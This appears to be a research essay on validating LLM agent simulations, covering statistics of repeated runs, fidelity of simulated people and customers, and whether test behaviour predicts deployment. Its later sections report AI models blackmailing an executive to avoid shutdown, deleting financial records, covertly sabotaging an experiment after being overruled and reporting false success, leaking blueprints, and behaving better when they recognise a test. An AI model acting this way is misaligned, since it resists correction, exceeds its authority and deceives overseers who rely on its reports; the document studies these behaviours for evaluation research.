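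Ignoring this kind of dependence leads to false findings. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 programming tasks from 40 software projects. When they treated tasks from the same project as independent, they found at least one false difference in 18.8% of simulations. Using the project as the unit of analysis reduced this to 3.5%.

Researchers also need to know what they can conclude when an event never happens. If an event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing nothing solves

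$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. If no assistant steals in 100 independent runs, the data are still compatible with a theft in up to about 3% of runs. Zhang and colleagues use the same rule for their quality check, which caught none of 23 defects and so might catch up to 13% of such defects.

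Kade, a Claude agent in Emergence World, committed no violations in 1,826 actions when it lived among other Claude agents. Even if those actions were independent, its true violation rate could have been as high as 0.16% by the rule of three. Its rate in the mixed world was 0.07%, which is below that limit, so the two records alone do not show that its rate rose.

For fewer than about 30 trials, the exact limit, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, is better. One crime-free run is compatible with crime in up to 95% of such runs, and five crime-free runs with crime in up to 45%. Akkil and colleagues report consistency between repeated runs, which is reassuring, but the number of crime-free runs would be more useful than the number of crime-free actions.

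### Finding the cause

If Model A's assistants steal more than Model B's, the cause may be the model, the scaffold, the wording of the character description, the shop or the other people in it. A factorial design tests these factors together by running every combination of their settings.

| Factor | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model A | Model B |
| Scaffold | Memory only | Memory and reflection |
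| Wording | Character described in prose | Same facts in a table |
| World | Shop | Warehouse with the same rules and sums of money |
| Population | Copies of the same model | Scripted, honest colleagues |

Five factors with two versions each make $2^5 = 32$ combinations. Running each combination twice gives 64 runs, and every run helps to test every factor. For example, the 32 runs with Model A and the 32 with Model B contain the same mixture of the other four factors, so the two groups differ only in the model.

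The design also reveals interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, Model A might steal more than Model B among copies of itself but not among honest colleagues. Researchers who started with honest colleagues and changed only one factor at a time would miss this. If 32 combinations are too many, a suitably chosen half can still separate the effects of each factor and each pair of factors, as long as interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

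In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. They tested four models and varied the format of the players' personas, the framing of the game and the format in which players saw past rounds. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

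| Model | Persona format | Framing of the game | Format of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when its strategic persona was written in a plain format, and 23.0% of the time when it was written in a more descriptive one. A study that used only one of these formats could have called the model highly cooperative or highly selfish, depending on which it used. Changing the memory format made a larger difference for Gemini than for GPT-5.2, but only GPT-5.2's difference was statistically significant, presumably because Gemini's results varied more between runs.

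The effect of persona format also depended on the opponent. The same change of format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75.2 points when it played a copy of itself, but by an average of 27.1 points against four opponents with fixed strategies. For DeepSeek V3.2, the effect was slightly smaller against a copy than against the fixed strategies. Testing wording with a single agent may therefore give a poor estimate of how much wording matters in a group.

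Some outcomes hide this sensitivity. In a simulated social network of 100 agents, Ye and colleagues changed the personas from bullet points to prose. GPT-5.2 agents still chose the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, 99.7% of the time, but they directed it at the same target only 55.1% of the time. Counting replies and reposts would have missed the change in who interacted with whom.

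Ye and colleagues recommend that researchers match their claims to the conditions they have tested. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) recommends varying the wording of prompts and personas, the starting conditions and the model settings, and notes that researchers rarely do this. Two wordings are a small sample of the possible ones, so a claim about a model in general needs to be tested with several wordings.

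Results also vary by chance between identical runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 attempts at tasks by six combinations of model and scaffold. Success rates from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model always choose its most probable next token. A two-point difference between single runs of two agents could therefore easily be due to chance.

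Social simulations have more opportunities to diverge, because one agent's choice changes what the others respond to. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier studies for relying on single runs. The researchers ran the same 30-day simulation of an online technology forum 30 times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulation's chance events. They treat the variation between runs as a result, since an average could hide differences in how similar forums develop.

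### Rankings that depend on the mix of scenarios

Researchers often reduce results from several scenarios to one ranking. An average score depends on how many scenarios of each kind the test includes. Elo ratings also depend on this mix, but they reflect only who won each contest, not the margin. An agent that wins a share $w$ of its contests against another ends up with an Elo rating about $400 \log_{10}(w/(1-w))$ points higher.

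In a hypothetical test, Agent A scores 0.9 and Agent B scores 0.4 whenever they haggle. In labour disputes, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.6. Neither agent ever changes its behaviour.

| Haggling : labour disputes | Average of A | Average of B | Higher average | Higher Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | A | A, by 191 points |
| 1 : 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 | A | B, by 191 points |
| 1 : 9 | 0.54 | 0.58 | B | B, by 382 points |

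In the middle row, A's one large win outweighs its three narrow losses in the average score, but not in the Elo rating. The organisers of the Concordia contest also had to choose a mix of scenarios, and a different mix might have produced a different winner. Publishing the scores for each scenario lets readers weight them to match the mix they expect in practice.

Ameur and colleagues recommend giving each agent a range of ranks. Its best possible rank is one more than the number of agents that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of agents minus the number that are clearly worse. If eight agents compete and none is clearly better than another, every agent's range is first to eighth, whereas a league table would order them by differences that could be due to chance.

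### The cost of repeating a run

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* used 25.58 billion tokens for 60,000 task attempts, or about 426,000 per attempt. A society of agents can need much more. The five published runs of Emergence World contain 70,489 actions, and the prompts that produced them are long.

Akkil and colleagues do not report total token use or cost, but both can be roughly estimated. If every action took one model call of 10,000 tokens, one run of all five worlds would use about 700 million tokens. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost about $700, and 30 runs of each world would cost about $21,000. Prompts ten times as long, or a model ten times as expensive, would raise the total for 30 runs to about $210,000. Thirty 15-day runs would also take well over a year one after another, so researchers would have to run many worlds at once.

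Smaller differences between conditions take more runs to detect. For a yes-or-no outcome that happens in about half of runs, such as a town's collapse, 30 runs give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and 100 runs reduce it to about 10. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. Thirty runs per condition were more than enough for Ye and colleagues to detect a shift of 75 points. But researchers would need nearly 390 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between collapse rates of 50% and 60%.

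Few teams could afford that many 15-day runs, but a handful of pilot runs can help them decide whether to spend a smaller budget on larger worlds or more of them. The pilots give a first estimate of how much worlds differ and how similar agents in the same world are. Researchers can also save a world's state just before an important decision and restart from that point many times. For example, thirty restarts from the moment after Flora burned Kade's home would show how often Kade retaliates, and would cost far less than thirty full runs. Measuring how often a town reaches that point would still require complete runs from the beginning.

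## Whether simulated people can stand in for real ones

Repeating a simulation makes its average result more precise, but it can't correct an error that every run shares. Suppose a shop wants an AI system to handle refunds, and the system's developers test it on simulated customers. If every simulated customer gives the order number at once and politely accepts the first offer, the system could pass thousands of runs and still fail with a real customer who has lost the receipt and is angry.

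Algorithmic fidelity is how closely a model reproduces the responses of a person or group when prompted with their background. A model can have high fidelity for one kind of response and low fidelity for another, for example if it predicts people's politics well but their spending badly. Researchers therefore have to measure fidelity separately for each question they want a simulation to answer, and again when they change the model.

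### A thousand people and their simulated counterparts

Joon Sung Park, who led the work on Smallville, also led the best-known measurement of this kind. It first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and the team has since revised and retitled it *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 US adults by voice for about two hours each, about everything from their childhoods to their views on current issues. The researchers then put each transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

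Each person and the matching simulation answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games, in which the people could win real money, and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later, the participants did it all again. People often change their answers, so the second round shows how well they can predict themselves. The first version of the study used this to normalise the results:

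$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of the person's answers that the simulation matches}}{\text{share of those answers that the person repeats two weeks later}}$$

One simulation can have a higher normalised accuracy than another despite matching fewer answers. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 100 questions. Ana repeats 80 of her answers two weeks later, and her simulation matches 68 of the originals, so its normalised accuracy is 68 ÷ 80, or 85%. Ben repeats only 60, and his simulation matches 54, so its normalised accuracy is 54 ÷ 60, or 90%.

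The first version reported a normalised accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a proposal for research on AI copies of individual people, points out that this does not mean the simulations gave the person's own answer 85% of the time. The revised version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, reports the two shares separately. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first. The gap in the last column is between 59.3%, the score for giving everyone the most common answer, and the participants' own 79.5%.

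| Basis for the prediction | Matching answers | Divided by 79.5% | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics (age, gender, race and so on) | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
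| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A program can reach a normalised accuracy of 75% here with no information about the individual. The interview closed half of the remaining gap, while demographics, the basis of many simulated populations, closed only a twentieth of it.

A simulation can also match participants' earlier answers more often than the participants do themselves. Someone who gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time will match their earlier answer 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time. A simulation that always gives the favoured answer will match it 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 80/68, or 118%.

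The interview is useful partly because it sometimes contains the answer. According to Park and colleagues, the transcripts contain a direct answer to about one question in ten, even though the researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview. For about four in ten, the transcripts provide a basis for inferring the answer. For example, someone who mentions studying full-time probably has no supervisor at work. How well an interview predicts a new kind of response therefore depends on what the person happened to talk about.

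The economic games show that fidelity on one measure does not guarantee fidelity on another. They included the prisoner's dilemma and a game about contributing to a common fund, which resemble the dilemmas that researchers set for groups of agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' choices differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21 on average. The simulations' average error was 0.27 when they were given only demographics, and adding the two-hour interview and survey answers did not reduce it (0.29). Predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The simulations' choices also tended to be closer than real people's to those that would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that people may express their values in interviews without showing how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

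### Accurate individuals and distorted groups

Suppose 60 of the shop's 100 customers would ask for a refund and 40 for an exchange. A simulator that predicts a refund for everyone is right about 60% of individuals, but it produces a population in which nobody wants an exchange. An AI system tested on that population would never have to handle an exchange.

Park and colleagues looked for such distortions across the whole sample. The table shows three of the eight they measured. In the first and last rows, they set the value for real participants to 1.

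| Measure | Real participants | Simulated from demographics | Simulated from interview and survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Size of experimental effects | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

The simulated people were too alike, and their politics predicted their other attitudes too well. Richer information roughly halved seven of the eight distortions, all except the tendency to maximise earnings in the games. The results also depend on the model. GPT-4o, which is much older, lost little of the variation between people when simulating them from demographics, so a newer model is not necessarily better in every respect.

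The inflated effects could mislead anyone who uses a simulation to plan an experiment. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. If a simulation overestimates the effect by a factor of 4.9, the researcher will recruit only about a twenty-fourth of the people required. The simulations ranked the five experiments by effect size fairly well, with a correlation of 0.92. But this is a small sample, and the experiments had already been published, so the model's training data may have described them.

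Simulated people can also drift towards stereotypes. The researchers compared each simulation with the real person and with another simulation that had only the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations built from the participant's short self-description agreed more with the demographic version than with the person, by 15.6 percentage points. Those built from the interview and survey answers agreed more with the person, by 3.6 points. Many simulated people have only a short character description, which may therefore lead the model to reproduce its picture of a group rather than the individual.

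### Why looking believable is weak evidence

Each simulated person in the 1,000-people study responded alone, so the study does not show how simulated people would behave after a week of living together, which most social simulations depend on. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed how researchers had checked simulations of interacting agents. They searched a large database of academic papers in March 2025, followed the references, and kept 35 studies that used language models to reproduce human social behaviour. They grouped the checks into five kinds, and the right-hand column of the table gives a question that each kind leaves open.

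| What researchers compared the simulation with | What a good match leaves open |
|---|---|
| The judgement of experts, crowdworkers or a language model | Would real people act this way? |
| Well-known social patterns | Did the pattern arise in the simulation, or had the model read about it? |
| Earlier simulations | Were the earlier simulations right? |
| Data from people, such as social media posts | Does the match extend to the behaviour under study? |
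| The same simulation with changed settings | Does it resemble anything outside itself? |

Larooij and Törnberg's review found that researchers often judged simulations by whether the behaviour looked right, or by measures only loosely connected to the mechanism they wanted to explain. The review doesn't cover later work, and only one person classified the studies, but its main objection doesn't depend on exact counts.

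Believability is weak evidence that a simulation is accurate, because several incompatible responses to the same event can all be believable. A customer who receives the wrong lantern might shout, ask politely for another, or keep it and never come back. A rater could find any of these believable without knowing how often each happens. Language models are also very good at producing plausible text, so a simulation that uses them is likely to seem believable whether or not it is accurate. Smallville's raters judged whether characters' answers were believable, which suited the aim of that study but would not validate a forecast about a real town.

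Reproducing a known pattern is also weak evidence that simulated people behave like real ones. Larooij and Törnberg warn that models may repeat findings from the scientific literature, much as they can recall textbook games. For example, a simulated town might become segregated because of the agents' choices or because the model's training data included Schelling's work on segregation.

The review calls for evidence from real people, results from more than one run, and a check on the outcome or mechanism that the simulation is meant to inform. The simulation does not have to copy reality in every detail. Under these requirements, a simulation of how rumours spread needs data on how rumours spread among real people, and convincing conversations are not enough.

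### Simulated customers against real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the conversations that simulated customers and real people have with a customer-service agent. It uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return an order, and software checks whether the agent leaves the company's database in the correct state. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent for both groups.

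The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8%. These models gave more information up front and objected less when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its turns were polite, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% for people. A population of such polite customers is not believable, even if any one of them might be.

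The researchers scored such habits with the formula

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

where $M$ is the simulator's rate and $H$ is the human rate. For politeness, GPT-4o scores 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. An overall index combined these scores with task success and customers' ratings of the agent. The best simulator reached 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another reached 92.7.

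Making a simulator more human in one respect can make it less so in another. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to reflect their findings, some of its habits became more like people's, but the model's overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or people also failed to fully match human behaviour. A simulator may also be tuned to the test. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) notes that one method led on a measure of naturalness after optimising its prompts with the measure's own categories.

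A good match on average can hide large errors. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench based on how often GPT-4o succeeded when it played both the customer and the agent. They took three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20, so the average with simulated customers was 50%. With people in the United States, the agent's average was 45.2%. The two averages were close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Across the six levels of difficulty, the success rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people and never with simulated customers, while on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

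The way the tasks were chosen may explain some of this. A task that failed all five runs probably did so partly by chance, and would do better in further simulated runs too. Chance is less likely to explain the large drop on the moderately difficult tasks.

The same study found that simulated customers represented some groups worse than others. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Results with simulated customers differed from those with real ones by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the two groups' success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. A developer who used only the simulated customers would have seen a single figure that did not show this disparity.

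Simulated customers can also lead developers to work on the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people, who more often misunderstood the task or followed it only partly. Fixing the errors that appear in simulation may therefore do little to help an agent serve confused customers.

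In both studies, the people were acting out a written task and had none of their own money at stake. Real customers may be even less patient, or may explain a problem better because it is their own.

### Whether agents keep their ranking

Inflated scores do little harm to a comparison between agents if they all rise equally, but unequal inflation can change the ranking. Suppose Agent A asks questions when a request is unclear, while Agent B acts on the first description it gets. B might succeed 78% of the time and A 75% with simulated customers who explain everything. With people who leave things out, B might fall to 60% and A only to 68%, which would put A ahead.

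Neither of the τ-bench studies can show whether this happens, because each tested people with only one agent. But Seshadri and colleagues showed that the choice of simulator affects an agent's score. The same agent succeeded on 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. If two companies each tested their agent with a different simulated customer, a difference of that size would be weak evidence that one agent was better.

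*SimulatorArena* (2025) provides more favourable evidence from mathematics tutoring and document writing. It used 909 conversations between people and AI assistants to test simulated users. When the simulators had profiles of users' backgrounds and writing styles, their ratings of assistants had a Spearman correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings. This is enough to separate strong assistants from weak ones, but the simulators could easily rank assistants with similar ratings in the wrong order.

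A simulator can also distort the rankings of agents in ways that standard checks miss. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as abandoning the original goal or stopping early, then applied measures of simulator quality adapted from three earlier studies, including *SimulatorArena*. Each set of measures detected only five or six of the faults. None detected a simulated user that favoured one agent, although this changed the agents' scores and ranks. Simulated users who accepted broken work even received higher combined scores than the unaltered ones.

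The team's measures detected all ten faults, but the team also designed the faults, so this result needs an independent test. When the team used these measures to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions, the simulator from *SimulatorArena* produced the ranking of agents closest to a reference ranking. A different simulator, which the team had built from user profiles, behaved most like real users. Researchers therefore can't assume that the most lifelike simulator will also rank agents best.

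### The evidence that each use requires

In their 2023 paper on Concordia, Vezhnevets and colleagues adopt a hierarchy of evidence from medicine and public policy. The examples here apply it to the shop's refund system.

| Evidence, from strongest to weakest | Example |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness in real life | The refund system that did best in simulation also does best with new customers in real shops |
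| Controlled experiments | Volunteers and simulated customers try the same tasks with the same system |
| Observational data | Simulated complaints resemble the complaints in the shop's records |
| Consistency with theory | Simulated customers complain more when the system treats them unfairly, as psychologists would expect |

The ladder does not include believability. The 1,000-person study and the comparisons on τ-bench are on the second rung because they used volunteers under controlled conditions. New data from real shops would be stronger evidence, partly because the results could not have been in the model's training data.

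Vezhnevets and colleagues also argue that a simulation needs less evidence if researchers use it only to decide what to study next. This is a reasonable defence of unvalidated simulations. A simulation, like a novel, can suggest a hypothesis without being accurate, because the evidence comes from a later test on people. The main drawback is the time researchers spend on false leads. The defence fails if researchers skip that test and report the hypothesis as a finding.

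Other uses need more.

| Use of the simulation | What it has to get right | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in an AI system | Whether a real user could cause the fault | The same fault with a real user, or a user's message that could plausibly cause it |
| Comparing two designs | Which one works better | A smaller comparison with people that gives the same order |
| Estimating a success rate | The rate itself, for each group of users | A representative sample of real users |
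| Predicting the effect of a policy | How people respond to the change | A trial of that policy or a similar one |

Simulated customers do not have to be typical to expose faults in an AI system. Developers might simulate a hundred furious customers, since one bad response from the system to a realistic message is enough to reveal a problem. Finding no faults is much weaker evidence, because real customers may do things that no simulated customer did.

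To compare agents, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing them broadly with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, including easy and hard ones from each domain. Developers should report whether the agents rank the same in both tests. They should also evaluate a simulator on different human conversations from those used to improve it. Agreement between several simulators helps rule out a quirk of one model, but all of them may be too polite in the same way.

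Predicting the effect of a policy is the most demanding use, because a simulation can get the direction of the effect right but its size badly wrong. For example, if a simulation overstated fivefold how much a more generous refund policy would increase sales, the shop's owner could adopt a policy that loses money.

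## Whether simulated behaviour predicts deployed behaviour

Suppose the shop's owner plans to put an AI system behind the counter, and the system has worked through a hundred simulated weeks without stealing anything. The owner will deploy the same system that was tested, and only the shop and its customers were simulated. The clean record could still mislead the owner in three ways. The system may have recognised the simulation as a test and behaved better than it would in a real shop. It may have played an honest assistant because its instructions described one, in which case different instructions could change its behaviour. Or the real shop may contain something the simulation left out, such as a customer who haggles for an hour.

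### How well models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models using 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, the researchers asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the interaction served a practical task or measured the model's performance. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

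The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three companies scored highest in its family. The share of tests a model catches depends on how many real conversations it also mistakes for tests, so an AUROC of 0.89 does not mean that Opus 4.6 catches 89% of tests.

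Small differences between models mean little here, because the score depends on where the real conversations come from. Every model rated sessions produced by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those from other models. Which model produced a session explained about 11% of the variation in scores, enough to change the models' ranking.

Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. Unprompted remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning give a lower limit. Developers report such remarks in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of runs with such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model can also distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found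 that a simple classifier could separate the two kinds of prompt using the internal activations of six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The paper also cites a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model remarked on being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

Simulated worlds are especially easy to recognise. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents a situation and writes everything the tested model sees, including the results of its tool calls. They showed another copy of the tested model one audit and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the copy could not tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time.

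The researchers also tried to make the audits more convincing. At each turn, the simulator drafted four versions of its next action and revised each twice, using criticism from a copy of the tested model. The copy then chose the version that looked most like real use. The last column of the table refers to a score that LLM judges gave for misbehaviour in general.

| Model under test | Ordinary audits that won | Refined audits that won | Misbehaviour in refined audits |
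|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still picked the real conversation more than nine times out of ten. In audits of coding agents, the researchers also ran the models inside software that programmers use, such as Claude Code. This raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21%, but the other four models stayed at 3% or below unless the researchers also refined the simulator's actions.

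### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Recognising a test may not change how a model behaves. The best-known evidence that it does comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. The model reads that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and will shut the model down that afternoon. In 100 runs of each version, Claude Opus 4 used the affair to blackmail Kyle 86% of the time when it faced only replacement, and 96% when its assigned goal also conflicted with the company's plans.

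Anthropic then added a notice to the instructions, telling the model that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should first consider which. The table shows the results of 500 runs.

| What Claude Opus 4 concluded | Share of runs | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| The situation was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It was an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | Not given |

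The gap between 55.1% and 6.5% suggests that the model behaves well when it suspects a test. But Anthropic did not control which runs the model took to be real, so the model may have been more likely to describe the situation as real when it was already reasoning towards blackmail. Anthropic also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

The notice is better evidence, because Anthropic controlled whether it appeared. Even if the model had blackmailed Kyle in every run where it reached no conclusion, the overall rate with the notice would have been about 30%, far below the 86% or more without it. Considering whether the situation was a test therefore seems to have greatly reduced blackmail. But the notice may have worked only by making the model deliberate for longer. Anthropic could check this by using a second notice to have the model think for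 equally long about something irrelevant, such as which country the company is in.

Experiments that directly manipulate models' awareness of being tested have had mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two that added remarks about testing to models' reasoning or removed them. In a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues, this changed how often models took covert actions. In a 2026 experiment by Knecht and colleagues on open models, it had at most a small effect on answers. The two experiments used different models and measured different outcomes, so both results could be right.

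Researchers can also alter a model's internal activations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This method works on a model with a known difference to remove. Nobody knows in advance how an ordinary model behaves when it believes a situation is real, so it is harder to tell whether an adjustment has succeeded.

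An awareness score is also a poor guide to how inaccurate a test result is. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that detecting a test, changing behaviour because of it, and responding to attempts to control it were only weakly related in open models. However, it examined the effect on behaviour in depth in only one model.

Greater realism can change the kind of misbehaviour as well as the amount. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 often found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to ignore it and had no one to turn to. It responded with drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. The refined audits never combined all three conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the organisation instead. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests that the ordinary audits stated openly, but in the refined audits it went along with similar harm that came up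 gradually in routine work.

The refined audits were also longer and subtler, and some strayed from the topic the researchers had set. The models may therefore have behaved differently because the situation had changed, whether or not they thought it was real. To isolate the effect of realism, researchers would have to keep the temptation the same and change only the details that reveal that the scenario is simulated.

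*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which routine work led to harm. GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of Marcus, the founder of a start-up that was closing down. It sent investors a notice containing a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. Later, after Marcus called a line recording a $35,000 transfer to him outdated, it deleted the line. It refused only when Marcus asked it to rewrite the board's minutes. In another run of the scenario, GPT-5.5 recognised the problem and would not send the notice. A test made up only of openly criminal requests would have missed the first failure, and a single run could have missed it too.

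Li and colleagues point out that a model that recognises a test might also behave badly, because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios may illustrate this. The model is a research agent in a fictional AI laboratory that has overruled its objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it zeroed out data that the experiment needed and reported a successful run. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 made a covert change, in a single run.

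Gemini 3.1 Pro also suspected a test more often than any other model, in 12 of its 20 runs. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%), a difference too small to distinguish from chance with so few runs. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined this one mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the results should not serve as a ranking.

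A model may also do well on a famous test because it read about the test in training. According to Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic reports that its later models do much better in the original blackmail scenarios. Anthropic also published those scenarios, so the later models may have read about them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence that such knowledge may make models behave more safely in tests, even when they never mention being tested. A low blackmail rate could therefore come from better training or from familiarity with the scenarios. A new scenario with the same conflict but a different plot would help to distinguish these explanations.

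### Playing the part the setting suggests

The arson tool in Emergence World was described as being for characters driven to revenge or chaos. A sceptic could argue that the models started fires because that was the obvious way to continue the story. Language models learn from enormous numbers of stories, and in a story, a tool with that description is there to start a fire. On this view, the fires reflect plot patterns the models learned, and they are little evidence of what the same models would do with the controls of a real building.

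The blackmail scenario is open to the same objection. In a post on the study, the blogger Simon Willison highlights Anthropic's own use of the term "Chekhov's gun", after the playwright's advice that a gun on the wall in the first act should go off later. Anthropic concedes that its prompts placed many important facts side by side. It had also closed off the alternatives, since colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and the rest of the board was out of reach. During development, Anthropic repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely in two Claude models.

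Anthropic's control runs only partly answer this objection. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, none of the 16 models blackmailed Kyle, although the evidence of the affair was still in his email, so the evidence alone was not enough to cause blackmail. But removing the threat also removed the character's motive, and a story about an email assistant with no grievance would not usually end in blackmail either. The result is therefore consistent with both explanations.

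The best reply to the sceptic is that deployed agents also act on roles and cues. A company that deploys an agent typically gives it a job and a goal, and may give it a name, and the agent then reads whatever arrives in its inbox. The goal can matter a great deal. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in a scenario where it could leak a military contractor's blueprints to a rival. It leaked them in 2% of runs when its goal was to put ethical principles first, 57% when it was to serve American interests, and 84% when it was to promote individual autonomy. A real customer could write any of these goals without intending harm, and a rival would still get the blueprints if the agent leaked them while playing a role.

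Real deployments have produced behaviour that looks like role-play. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* describes a Claude model that ran a snack shop in Anthropic's office. On 1 April 2025, it insisted that it could deliver products in person while wearing a blazer, and sent panicked messages to the building's security staff. The model may have claimed to have a body because it was in the role of a shopkeeper, who would normally have one. Lynch and colleagues recount another case, in which a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his decision.

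The reply is convincing only if the cues in the simulation resemble those in the deployment. A property manager is unlikely to describe a heating control as a tool for revenge, so a fire that depends on that description predicts little about an agent that manages heating. To find out whether the fire depends on the description, researchers would need to vary the story and the incentive separately.

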